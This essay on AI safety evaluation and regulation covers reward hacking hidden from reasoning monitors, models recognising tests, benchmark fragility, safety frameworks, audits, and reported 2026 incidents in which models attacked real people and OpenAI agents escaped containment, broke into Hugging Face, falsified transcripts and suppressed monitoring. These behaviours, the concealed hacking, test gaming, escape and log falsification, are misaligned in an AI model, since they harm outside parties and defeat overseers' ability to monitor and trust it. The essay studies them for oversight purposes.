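Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behaviour. One such behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model gets credit in training by taking a shortcut, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts.

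Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer who counted only hacking-related words would have thought that the model was improving. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a further result from Google's report, that features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common.

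If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, every 1,000 hacks at the start would become 1,260 at the end, and the number of silent ones would roughly quadruple, from 112 to about 459. The share of hacks that the model mentioned fell by just over a quarter, from 88.8 to 63.6 percent, while the word count fell by 61 percent, so the word count overstated the decline in the model's openness.

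The result comes from one small training run that did not feed into any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The measure deteriorated only where training had put pressure on it, as Goodhart's law would predict, even though no one intended to game it.

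Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator who set a limit on suspicious reasoning would give developers a reason to penalise it.

Outsiders may not know how well a model can control its reasoning until someone builds a test for it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, but that nobody knew it when Google released the model because no benchmark for it existed yet.

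### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test questions often look artificial, and a model may have seen similar ones in training. If it behaves more safely when it detects a test, its score will overstate how safely it behaves elsewhere.

As an invented example, suppose one model in ten is unsafe. Safe models pass the test 99 percent of the time. Unsafe models pass 20 percent of the time if they mistake the test for real use, and 99 percent of the time if they recognise it as a test.

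| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 99% | 10% |

In the top row, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 10 percent to about 2 percent, while in the bottom row the official learns nothing from the test.

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

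Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the incident in simulation and read the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

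The model thought nobody real was involved, but that belief may not have driven the attacks, because AISI found that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, since a model can be wrong about whether it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 was in July. Good behaviour from a model that recognises the test deserves less weight, because it may show only how the model acts when it thinks someone is watching.

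Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Comparing only the runs in which a model's output never mentions a test would help but not settle the question, because researchers detect awareness mainly from that output. Google's accidental penalty showed that a model can stop writing about something without changing what it does.

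Developers have started to report on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon has a section on both in its assessment of weapons risks. The tests in that assessment measure dangerous ability, so a model that deliberately underperforms looks safer.

### Do regulators need a theory of how AI works?

Stanovsky and colleagues think that benchmarks cannot support approval before release, even if their designers fix many of these faults. They compare AI with cars. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h, a regulator can conclude without another test that it should also protect them at 60, because engineers have a causal theory of how speed and the car's construction affect the result. There is no comparable theory of which features of a request determine how an AI model will respond, so a good score on one set of requests does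 not guarantee a good score on another.

To test whether wording affects safety scores, researchers wrote 160 requests from AIRBench in 20 ways each, keeping the meaning the same, and put them to 11 models, for 35,200 responses in all. Changes as small as switching from lower to upper case could turn a refusal into dangerous help. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20.

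Some of that variation is probably chance, since only about a quarter of the compared pairs of results differed significantly. The scores can still clearly distinguish a model that scores between 70 and 90 percent from one that scores between 30 and 40. But if a law set a pass mark of 85 percent, the first model could pass or fail depending on who wrote the questions.

One objection is that cars and medicines are uncertain too. Stanovsky and colleagues reply that when those products cause harm, scientists correct their theories and regulators change the tests. They cite thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. The example partly weakens their argument, because American regulators responded by demanding more rigorous trials, and a trial can show that a drug is safe enough without explaining how it works. Trial results are convincing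 because participants resemble later patients and the drug does not change after approval.

Gadi Perl, who co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*, has since proposed a statistical alternative with Natan Levy. A public authority would first decide what failure rate is acceptable and under what conditions, such as glare on the camera of a self-braking car. A tester would then estimate whether the system stays below that rate, without needing to look inside it.

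Counting failures directly becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. The table shows how many independent tests a system must pass, with no failures, to give 99 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below the acceptable one.

| Acceptable failure rate | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion |

Levy and Perl's example uses a failure limit of one in a billion per hour, taken from aviation. Their method avoids billions of tests by measuring how close the system comes to failing. The tester makes many small random changes to an image and records the system's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. Suppose this confidence averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system fails if it reaches 0.50, which is six standard deviations above the average. If the results follow a bell curve,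 the chance of failure is about one in a billion, and the tester could report that figure after a few hundred images.

The estimate then depends on the bell curve holding far beyond anything the tester has observed. On a small network where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the method came within one percentage point of it. That is accurate enough to tell a failure rate of 2 percent from one of 10 percent, but it is almost no evidence that the method can estimate a rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that results from language models often don't fit the curve, in which case the formal guarantee does not hold. Their braking example is an illustration and did not involve testing a real car.

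The method also excludes deliberate attacks, which account for much of regulators' worry about chatbots. Glare hits a camera by chance, but someone seeking help with a weapon can keep rewording a request until it works. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is about 63 percent.

The demand for a causal theory is therefore too strong for a system that faces ordinary variation, provided the tester samples conditions like those of real use. It is more reasonable for a chatbot facing determined attackers. Stanovsky and colleagues would require human oversight of AI in high-risk uses, however well it scored, with audits based on what systems do after release. They accept that the human could end up approving the AI's decisions without scrutiny, and Levy and Perl cite research showing that people tend to defer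 to automated decisions.

### Scores and recorded harm

The studies by Ren, Yu and Stanovsky and their colleagues compare safety scores with general ability, estimated exposure and the effects of rewording. None of these is a record of harm. Yu and colleagues' adjustment for real conversations comes closest to checking outcomes, but it estimates how often a model would answer a dangerous request, not whether anybody was hurt. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

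An outcome check would compare each model's benchmark scores before release with the number of confirmed harmful incidents per million conversations afterwards. Developers hold most of the data, and a company that searched harder for incidents would find more of them and look worse. Someone outside the companies would therefore have to define an incident and check that all the companies were searching equally hard. Comparing each benchmark with the relevant kind of incident would be more useful than testing one overall score, because a model can become more truthful and more helpful to criminals at the same time.

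## Safety frameworks and outside audits of frontier developers

Much of the risk from a model depends on the company that trains it, which benchmarks of the model don't test. A regulator may want to know how securely the company runs its experiments, who can stop a release, and what staff do when something goes wrong. The EU and California now expect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to put this in writing. The main document is a safety framework, in which a developer lists the dangers it tests for and which extra precautions it would take in response to which results.

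Anyone can check a company's website to see whether it has published a safety framework, but only someone with access to the company can check whether staff follow it. A developer could also follow its framework fully without reducing the risk, if the framework requires the wrong measures.

### What the EU code and SB 53 require

The EU's AI Act sets out developers' duties in general terms, and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused and must show its compliance with the Act another way. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law to regulate frontier developers.

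The table gives the main duties of the largest developers and what an official can check about each.

| Duty | EU code | SB 53 | What officials can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Send it to the EU's AI Office and reassess it at least once a year | Publish it, review it every year and explain major changes within 30 days | That it exists |
| Following the framework | Carry out the commitments in it | Comply with it and make no materially false statements about doing so | That the company followed it |
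| Report on each new model | Give the AI Office the risk assessment and the reasons for accepting the risk | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | That it exists |
| Outside evaluation | Use independent evaluators, with some exceptions | State how far outside evaluators took part | That it happened (EU) or that a statement exists (California) |
| Decision to proceed | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable under the company's own criteria | No general duty | That the company applied its own criteria |
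| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | That a report exists |

None of these duties requires an official to find out whether the risk fell. The European Commission comes closest to doing this, because the AI Act lets it demand information and test a model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer, so a company can make violations less likely by promising less.

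Incident reports would be the most useful documents for an outcome check, but SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. A developer must report losing control of a model if somebody dies or is injured as a result. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break into another company's computers without the developer clearly having to report it.

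### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Many frameworks rely on capability thresholds. The developer promises, for example, to add safeguards or delay the release if a model becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached it.

Anthropic used a policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023 and replaced it with a much looser version in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and improve the rest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company mainly argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible rivals could take the lead. It also said the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have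 triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

The pressure can bias results without anybody lying. Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards once a model can complete 50 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and four reasonable ways of running the test give 44, 48, 53 and 57 percent. If the safeguards would delay a release by three months, staff have a strong reason to look for flaws in the last two results and much less reason to question the first two. Something similar may explain the German banks' low estimates of default risk.

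An incentive to misjudge a model is not proof that Anthropic did so. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. This is some evidence that a company can respond to inconclusive results with caution, although the safeguards cost much less than a pause would have.

The new policy reduces the pressure by making less depend on the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic will publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months and a roadmap of its safety plans, which it may change. It will also "work towards a practice of" getting outside experts to review the risk reports in public. Staff have less reason to understate the risks if they know that a frank report will not automatically stop a release, but this also means that such a report may not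 stop a dangerous release.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many of its earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who was not at the company when it made them, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. In his post on the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he had hoped governments would treat companies' voluntary practices as a floor for regulation, a hope that did not depend on the commitments being ironclad. SB 53 partly fulfilled that hope. But the law enforces whatever a company has written, so an attorney general can do little if the company has written only aspirational goals.

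Outsiders also have to keep track of which promises were in force at a given time. Anthropic's version list shows three further revisions between April and May 2026, the last of which changed one of the thresholds. Frequent changes may simply mean that the company is learning, and SB 53's requirement to explain major changes makes it easier to tell whether that is the reason.

### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) starts from the fact that most safety evidence consists of a model's answers and actions in tests. This evidence can show that a model has a dangerous ability or treats two groups differently, but it cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues without revealing it. A model that conceals such a goal throughout a test produces the same results as a model that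 never had one, so even a regulator with complete access to a company's test results might not be able to tell the two apart. This is a practical problem because some models can recognise tests.

Seth and Sankarapu call the mismatch the audit gap. To measure it for a particular law, they use a five-step scale of access, from a model's answers, through company documents, to increasingly full access to the model's internals. They compare the access that the law's evidence seems to require with the access that outside testers normally get. They rate the gap green if testers already have enough access, amber if a special arrangement could provide it, and red if nobody currently provides it at scale.

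Their inventory has 21 instruments (laws, guidelines and treaties). Seventeen date from after 2019 and come from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four, including SB 1047, are included for comparison. Of the seven they discuss in detail, Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme does best, with a mix of green and amber, because many of its questions concern things that tests can measure. The EU's duties for the largest models are marked amber, and SB 53 is the only one of the seven marked red.

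The red mark seems too harsh as a verdict on the law. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and then to do what it said, and an investigator could check much of that with documents and interviews. The law does not require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company can satisfy a law without proving the underlying claim, and say they are interested in whether the claim is proven. The gap they describe is therefore mostly between what the evidence proves and what a reader might think it proves. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal texts, and they list civil penalties among the things California gave up between SB 1047 and SB 53, although SB 53 has them.

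Their argument about outside checks is stronger. SB 1047 would have required a third party to assess safety, and SB 53 replaced this with disclosure, which the industry welcomed as more flexible. Politics and cost probably explain this change better than a preference for documents that are easy to read, since the governor vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it picked out models by size instead of by how people used them.

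### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want laws to say plainly what tests can establish, and to treat claims about measurable abilities separately from claims that something is absent. They also propose a voluntary pilot in which outside testers examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The developer first makes a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It then supplies three kinds of evidence along with the usual refusal rates:

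- A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that tries to predict from the internal activity whether a request is one the model should refuse.
- **Activation patching** changes selected parts of that activity to see whether the model stops refusing, which helps to show which parts cause the refusals.
- A **before-and-after comparison** checks whether the pattern appeared during safety training.

The tester repeats this work inside a sealed computing environment that keeps the model secret. An independent body sets the minimum results in advance, and the tester publishes a report whether or not the developer's evidence holds up. The proposed minimum for the probe is a 0.95 probability of scoring a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

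Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of a model's deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. The usefulness of such a probe depends on how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses would include 100 deceptive ones. A probe that catches 95 percent would find 95 of them and also flag 999 honest responses, so fewer than one in ten flagged responses would be deceptive. An investigator could use the probe to decide what to read first, but could not treat a flag as proof of deception.

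The pilot also starts with refusals, which ordinary tests already measure fairly well, rather than the harder problem of hidden objectives that motivates it. To train a probe for a hidden objective, researchers need examples of a model pursuing one, and they can't be sure that artificial examples resemble the real thing. The full method is impractical for the largest models, though parts of it work on models with up to about 70 billion parameters. A developer could also train a model to show the pattern that the tester looks for. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk and ask for three kinds of evidence partly because it is harder to fake them all. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims, which seems sensible.

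### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, decision-making and the AI systems that only staff use. Depending on the audit, auditors might interview staff and see a model's internals, training records and how the company allocates its computing power. Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

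| Level | Access | What the auditor can claim | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Findings about a particular system, if that information is right | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Findings about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
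| AAL-3 | Broad enough to check many of the assumptions that lower levels accept | Greater confidence about systems, procedures and risks across the company | No |
| AAL-4 | Deep enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

A scale like this is useful because people who hear "audited" tend to assume the highest level. But it grades the audit, not the company. A developer that did badly in an AAL-2 audit could still advertise the audit, and a customer might think that better than a clean report at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses. If a contract asked only for "AAL-2", companies would have reason to look for the most lenient auditor who could award it.

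Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise" and propose several protections. Every report would state the audit's scope and conclusions as well as its level. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, which can happen within days of a software update. Standard contracts would make it harder to shop around for a friendly auditor. A new body would inspect auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for firms that audit American listed companies. They also want to find ways to pay auditors that reduce their dependence on the companies they examine. New York's hiring audits show why that matters, since some employers paid for an audit and then withheld the results.

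If these protections work, a developer would find it hard to get the level without doing the work it requires. None of the protections involves comparing an auditor's conclusions with later incidents, although Brundage and colleagues expect standards to improve as real outcomes become known.

### Two scorecards

People who cannot commission an audit can consult published ratings of developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts grades developers in six areas. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well developers identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they divide responsibility for them. Both groups published ratings in July 2025.

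| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |
| Main evidence | Public documents, companies' answers to a survey and some test results | Published policies and other public documents |
| Disclosure or conduct? | Mostly disclosure, with some conduct | Mostly disclosure and written commitments |

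Both groups ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and neither thought any company was doing well. They disagreed about Google DeepMind and Meta. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, told Time magazine that Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. A rater who gave more credit for the research could reasonably have ranked Google higher. ESG raters disagree for similar reasons. Here too, the groups may agree on the top two partly because they read the same documents.

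A year later, in July 2026, the two highest-ranked companies were both involved in serious incidents, Anthropic through Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the UK tests and OpenAI through its agents' attack on another company. The ranking could still have been right, because OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable models and let outsiders investigate them, which makes their failures more likely to happen and to come to light. But a customer would have been wrong to take a high grade as a sign that a company could control its models.

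### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment where OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

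Two later documents can be compared with what OpenAI had told the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after OpenAI invited it in. The California Attorney General filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in November. The complaint is one side's case, and no court has ruled on it. The second column relies on the complaint's summary of OpenAI's assurances.

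| Subject | What OpenAI had said | What METR found | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | It tested models in secure environments strong enough to stop them from breaking out | About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack | The environment was flawed and the attack foreseeable |
| Monitoring | It kept experiments under constant oversight | Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated | OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack |
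| Safeguards and policies | It had suitable safeguards throughout development | Outside the focus of the investigation | OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies |

According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged in its own report, published the same day as METR's, that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Nobody disputes that containment failed, but people disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen this and whether its earlier statements were deceptive.

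*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson, who said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson added that since the attack, OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. There is some support for the claim that other labs face the same challenge. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. But this only partly answers the charge of deception, which concerns what OpenAI told the public about its own controls. If every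 developer knew that containment was unreliable, strong assurances would be harder to defend.

The attack was one of many incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these. The others may have been minor or still under investigation, but outsiders cannot tell because, according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to provide details of all of them.

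The company's internal count of lost agents was more informative than the published assurances. A regulator that received this count every quarter, with a short description of each case, would have learned more about containment than from any statement that the test environment was secure. To compare developers, it would also need a common definition of a lost agent.

California sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading business practices, and its public nuisance law, rather than basing its case on SB 53's penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum, but the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The attack did not meet SB 53's main test for a loss of control because nobody was hurt. It is less clear whether it met the test for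 a model that deceives its developer, because the attack began inside a hacking evaluation but went well beyond it.

### What METR could see

People believed that only one or two OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face until an outside investigation by METR put the number at roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

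In other respects the investigation was narrow. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The investigation did not cover the company's planned repairs or a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. Because there was so much material, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the basic terms of the work. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

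METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It also says that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This disclosure makes the report more credible, and it shows how much independence an investigator can lose when the company decides whether to invite it back.

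It would be hard to give this investigation a single assurance level, because METR saw more of the agents' reasoning than most outside testers do but much less of the company than an AAL-2 audit should cover. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to have access to the training data and be able to run the models involved.

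### Promises that outsiders can use

OpenAI's published documents did not reveal the attack, but critics could compare them with what happened. They had already done this in a smaller dispute in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as the first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's framework. Within about a week, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim, based on that framework, that the release had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". According to Fortune, the company also said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the model's safety report had been meant to clarify it. State officials would not confirm or deny an investigation.

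The group had a standard to cite only because the company had published a framework. But the company had written the standard and could also explain what it had meant, so outsiders could not settle the argument. Clearer wording would have helped both sides, but a developer has little reason to write more clearly if it expects others to use its framework against it.

The attorney general's case relies on published statements in the same way. If OpenAI had not described its test environments, the state could not argue that the company misled people about them. Boone notes that the complaint also uses OpenAI's later disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those disclosures gave the public information it would not otherwise have had, but because they also helped the state sue, a rival's lawyers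 might well advise publishing less wherever the law allows it.

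## What keeps a safety measure honest

METR worried that a harsh report on OpenAI might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had a stronger reason to be lenient, because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. A controlled experiment there tested the effect of having someone else choose and pay the auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

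The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered the dirtier ones to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke, and sent the readings to the board. The rules looked strict because an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify any auditor who filed false reports.

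Nobody trusted the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. The board did little with the reports, and manufacturers asked the court to scrap the scheme. According to a Harvard Kennedy School (2016) teaching case, the court refused in 2010 and told the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

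Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
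- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

Repeating only one in five readings can still deter an auditor from inventing them. If a college has an independent 20 percent chance of repeating each reading, it has an 89 percent chance of repeating at least one of ten invented readings.

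The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants. The table shows that sample's results for particles in boiler smoke.

| Level of particles | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Well below it | 20% | 22% |

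Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The change in their incentives therefore explains the result better than a change in who did the auditing.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The board often cut off power or threatened closure when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so for small breaches, so accurate readings put the worst polluters at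 the greatest risk of punishment.

The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants improved but mostly stayed above the limits. In the auditors' reports, that share was 15 percentage points lower under the new rules. An official who judged the reform by reported compliance would have thought it had made pollution worse.

The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the size of the effect on reporting. It depends partly on extreme readings at a few plants under the old rules, and capping those readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues have good reason to think the readings were real, since other samples from the same plants were also very high. The reform did not increase the share of plants that submitted audits, and about 30 percent of those under the new rules submitted none in each year.

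The experiment also cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this change had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues think higher fees alone would have achieved little, since auditors could have pocketed the money.

They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2012 the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes. Two years of results cannot show whether the auditors and the people checking them would eventually start to collude.

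### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

Gujarat's readings measured pollution well once somebody took them honestly. Europe's carbon dioxide test for cars had a different fault. A carmaker could follow the procedure exactly and still get a figure well below the car's emissions on the road.

The European Union limits the average emissions of each carmaker's new cars, as measured in a laboratory. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), report that cars registered in 2001 emitted about 4 percent more on the road than in the laboratory. For cars registered in 2016, the gap was about 37 percent.

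Volkswagen's test-recognising software, which American regulators uncovered in 2015, concealed emissions of nitrogen oxides, not carbon dioxide. Carmakers could legally widen the gap between carbon dioxide emissions in tests and on the road. For example, an engine that switches off whenever the car stops saves more fuel in a test with many stops than on a motorway. The gap's steady growth is consistent with carmakers gaming the tests, but the figures cannot show how much of it they intended.

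In 2017 the EU began replacing its old laboratory test for cars with one closer to normal driving, and introduced road tests that measure nitrogen oxides with portable equipment. According to a European Commission report, national authorities must now also check official carbon dioxide values by testing cars already in use. Since 2021 new cars have carried devices that record their fuel use and distance travelled. The law requires the Commission to monitor these records so that the official values stay representative, according to the European Environment Agency.

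Díaz and colleagues used records from about 8 million cars. The table shows how far emissions on the road exceeded the official figure.

| Year of registration | Combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The latest available results, for 2023, cover only 13 percent of that year's combustion cars and 16 percent of its plug-in hybrids, because data from newer cars take time to arrive. The estimates also vary with the method and sample. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reports that the Commission put the gap for 2021 at 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesel.

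Plug-in hybrids do so badly because the official figure depends on an assumption about how much people drive them on electricity. If that assumption is wrong, the figure can be far off even when the laboratory measures both driving modes perfectly. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre with its engine running and nothing on battery power. If the test assumes that drivers use the battery for 85 percent of their distance, the official figure is 150 × 0.15, or 22.5 grams. If they actually use it for 25 percent, the car emits 150 × 0.75, or 112.5 grams, which is five times as much.

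Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars fell by 28 percent, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. Most of the on-road improvement came from people buying electric cars. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official figure fell by 16 percent and the on-road estimate by only 1 percent.

The monitors also helped settle a dispute over the size of the gap. In 2024 the ICCT used fuel records that drivers had entered on a German website to estimate the gap at 14 percent. Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* quotes the carmakers' association ACEA, which objected that these data were "not fully representative" and that the on-board monitors were the only official source. The monitors have since shown a larger gap. ACEA also said that a few years of data were too little to show a trend. That was a fair point about combustion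 cars, whose gap has barely changed since 2021.

The gap remains even though regulators know about it. The EU changed its assumptions about plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, estimates that the new assumptions will reduce the gap from about 300 percent to about 200 percent. But New Energy World reports that an early draft in the European Parliament would freeze further corrections. The Commission must also assess a mechanism that would adjust a carmaker's results from 2030 if that carmaker's gap grew.

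Replacing a test can give companies a new way to game the rules. If regulators set future limits as a percentage cut from results on the new test, a carmaker benefits from a high first result. A 15 percent cut from 120 grams gives a limit of 102, while the same cut from 130 gives 110.5. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, a report by the clean-transport campaign group Transport & Environment, warned that raising the first results by 10 grams would wipe out more than half of the fuel savings expected from EU rules up to 2025.

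### Two versions of the same harmful post

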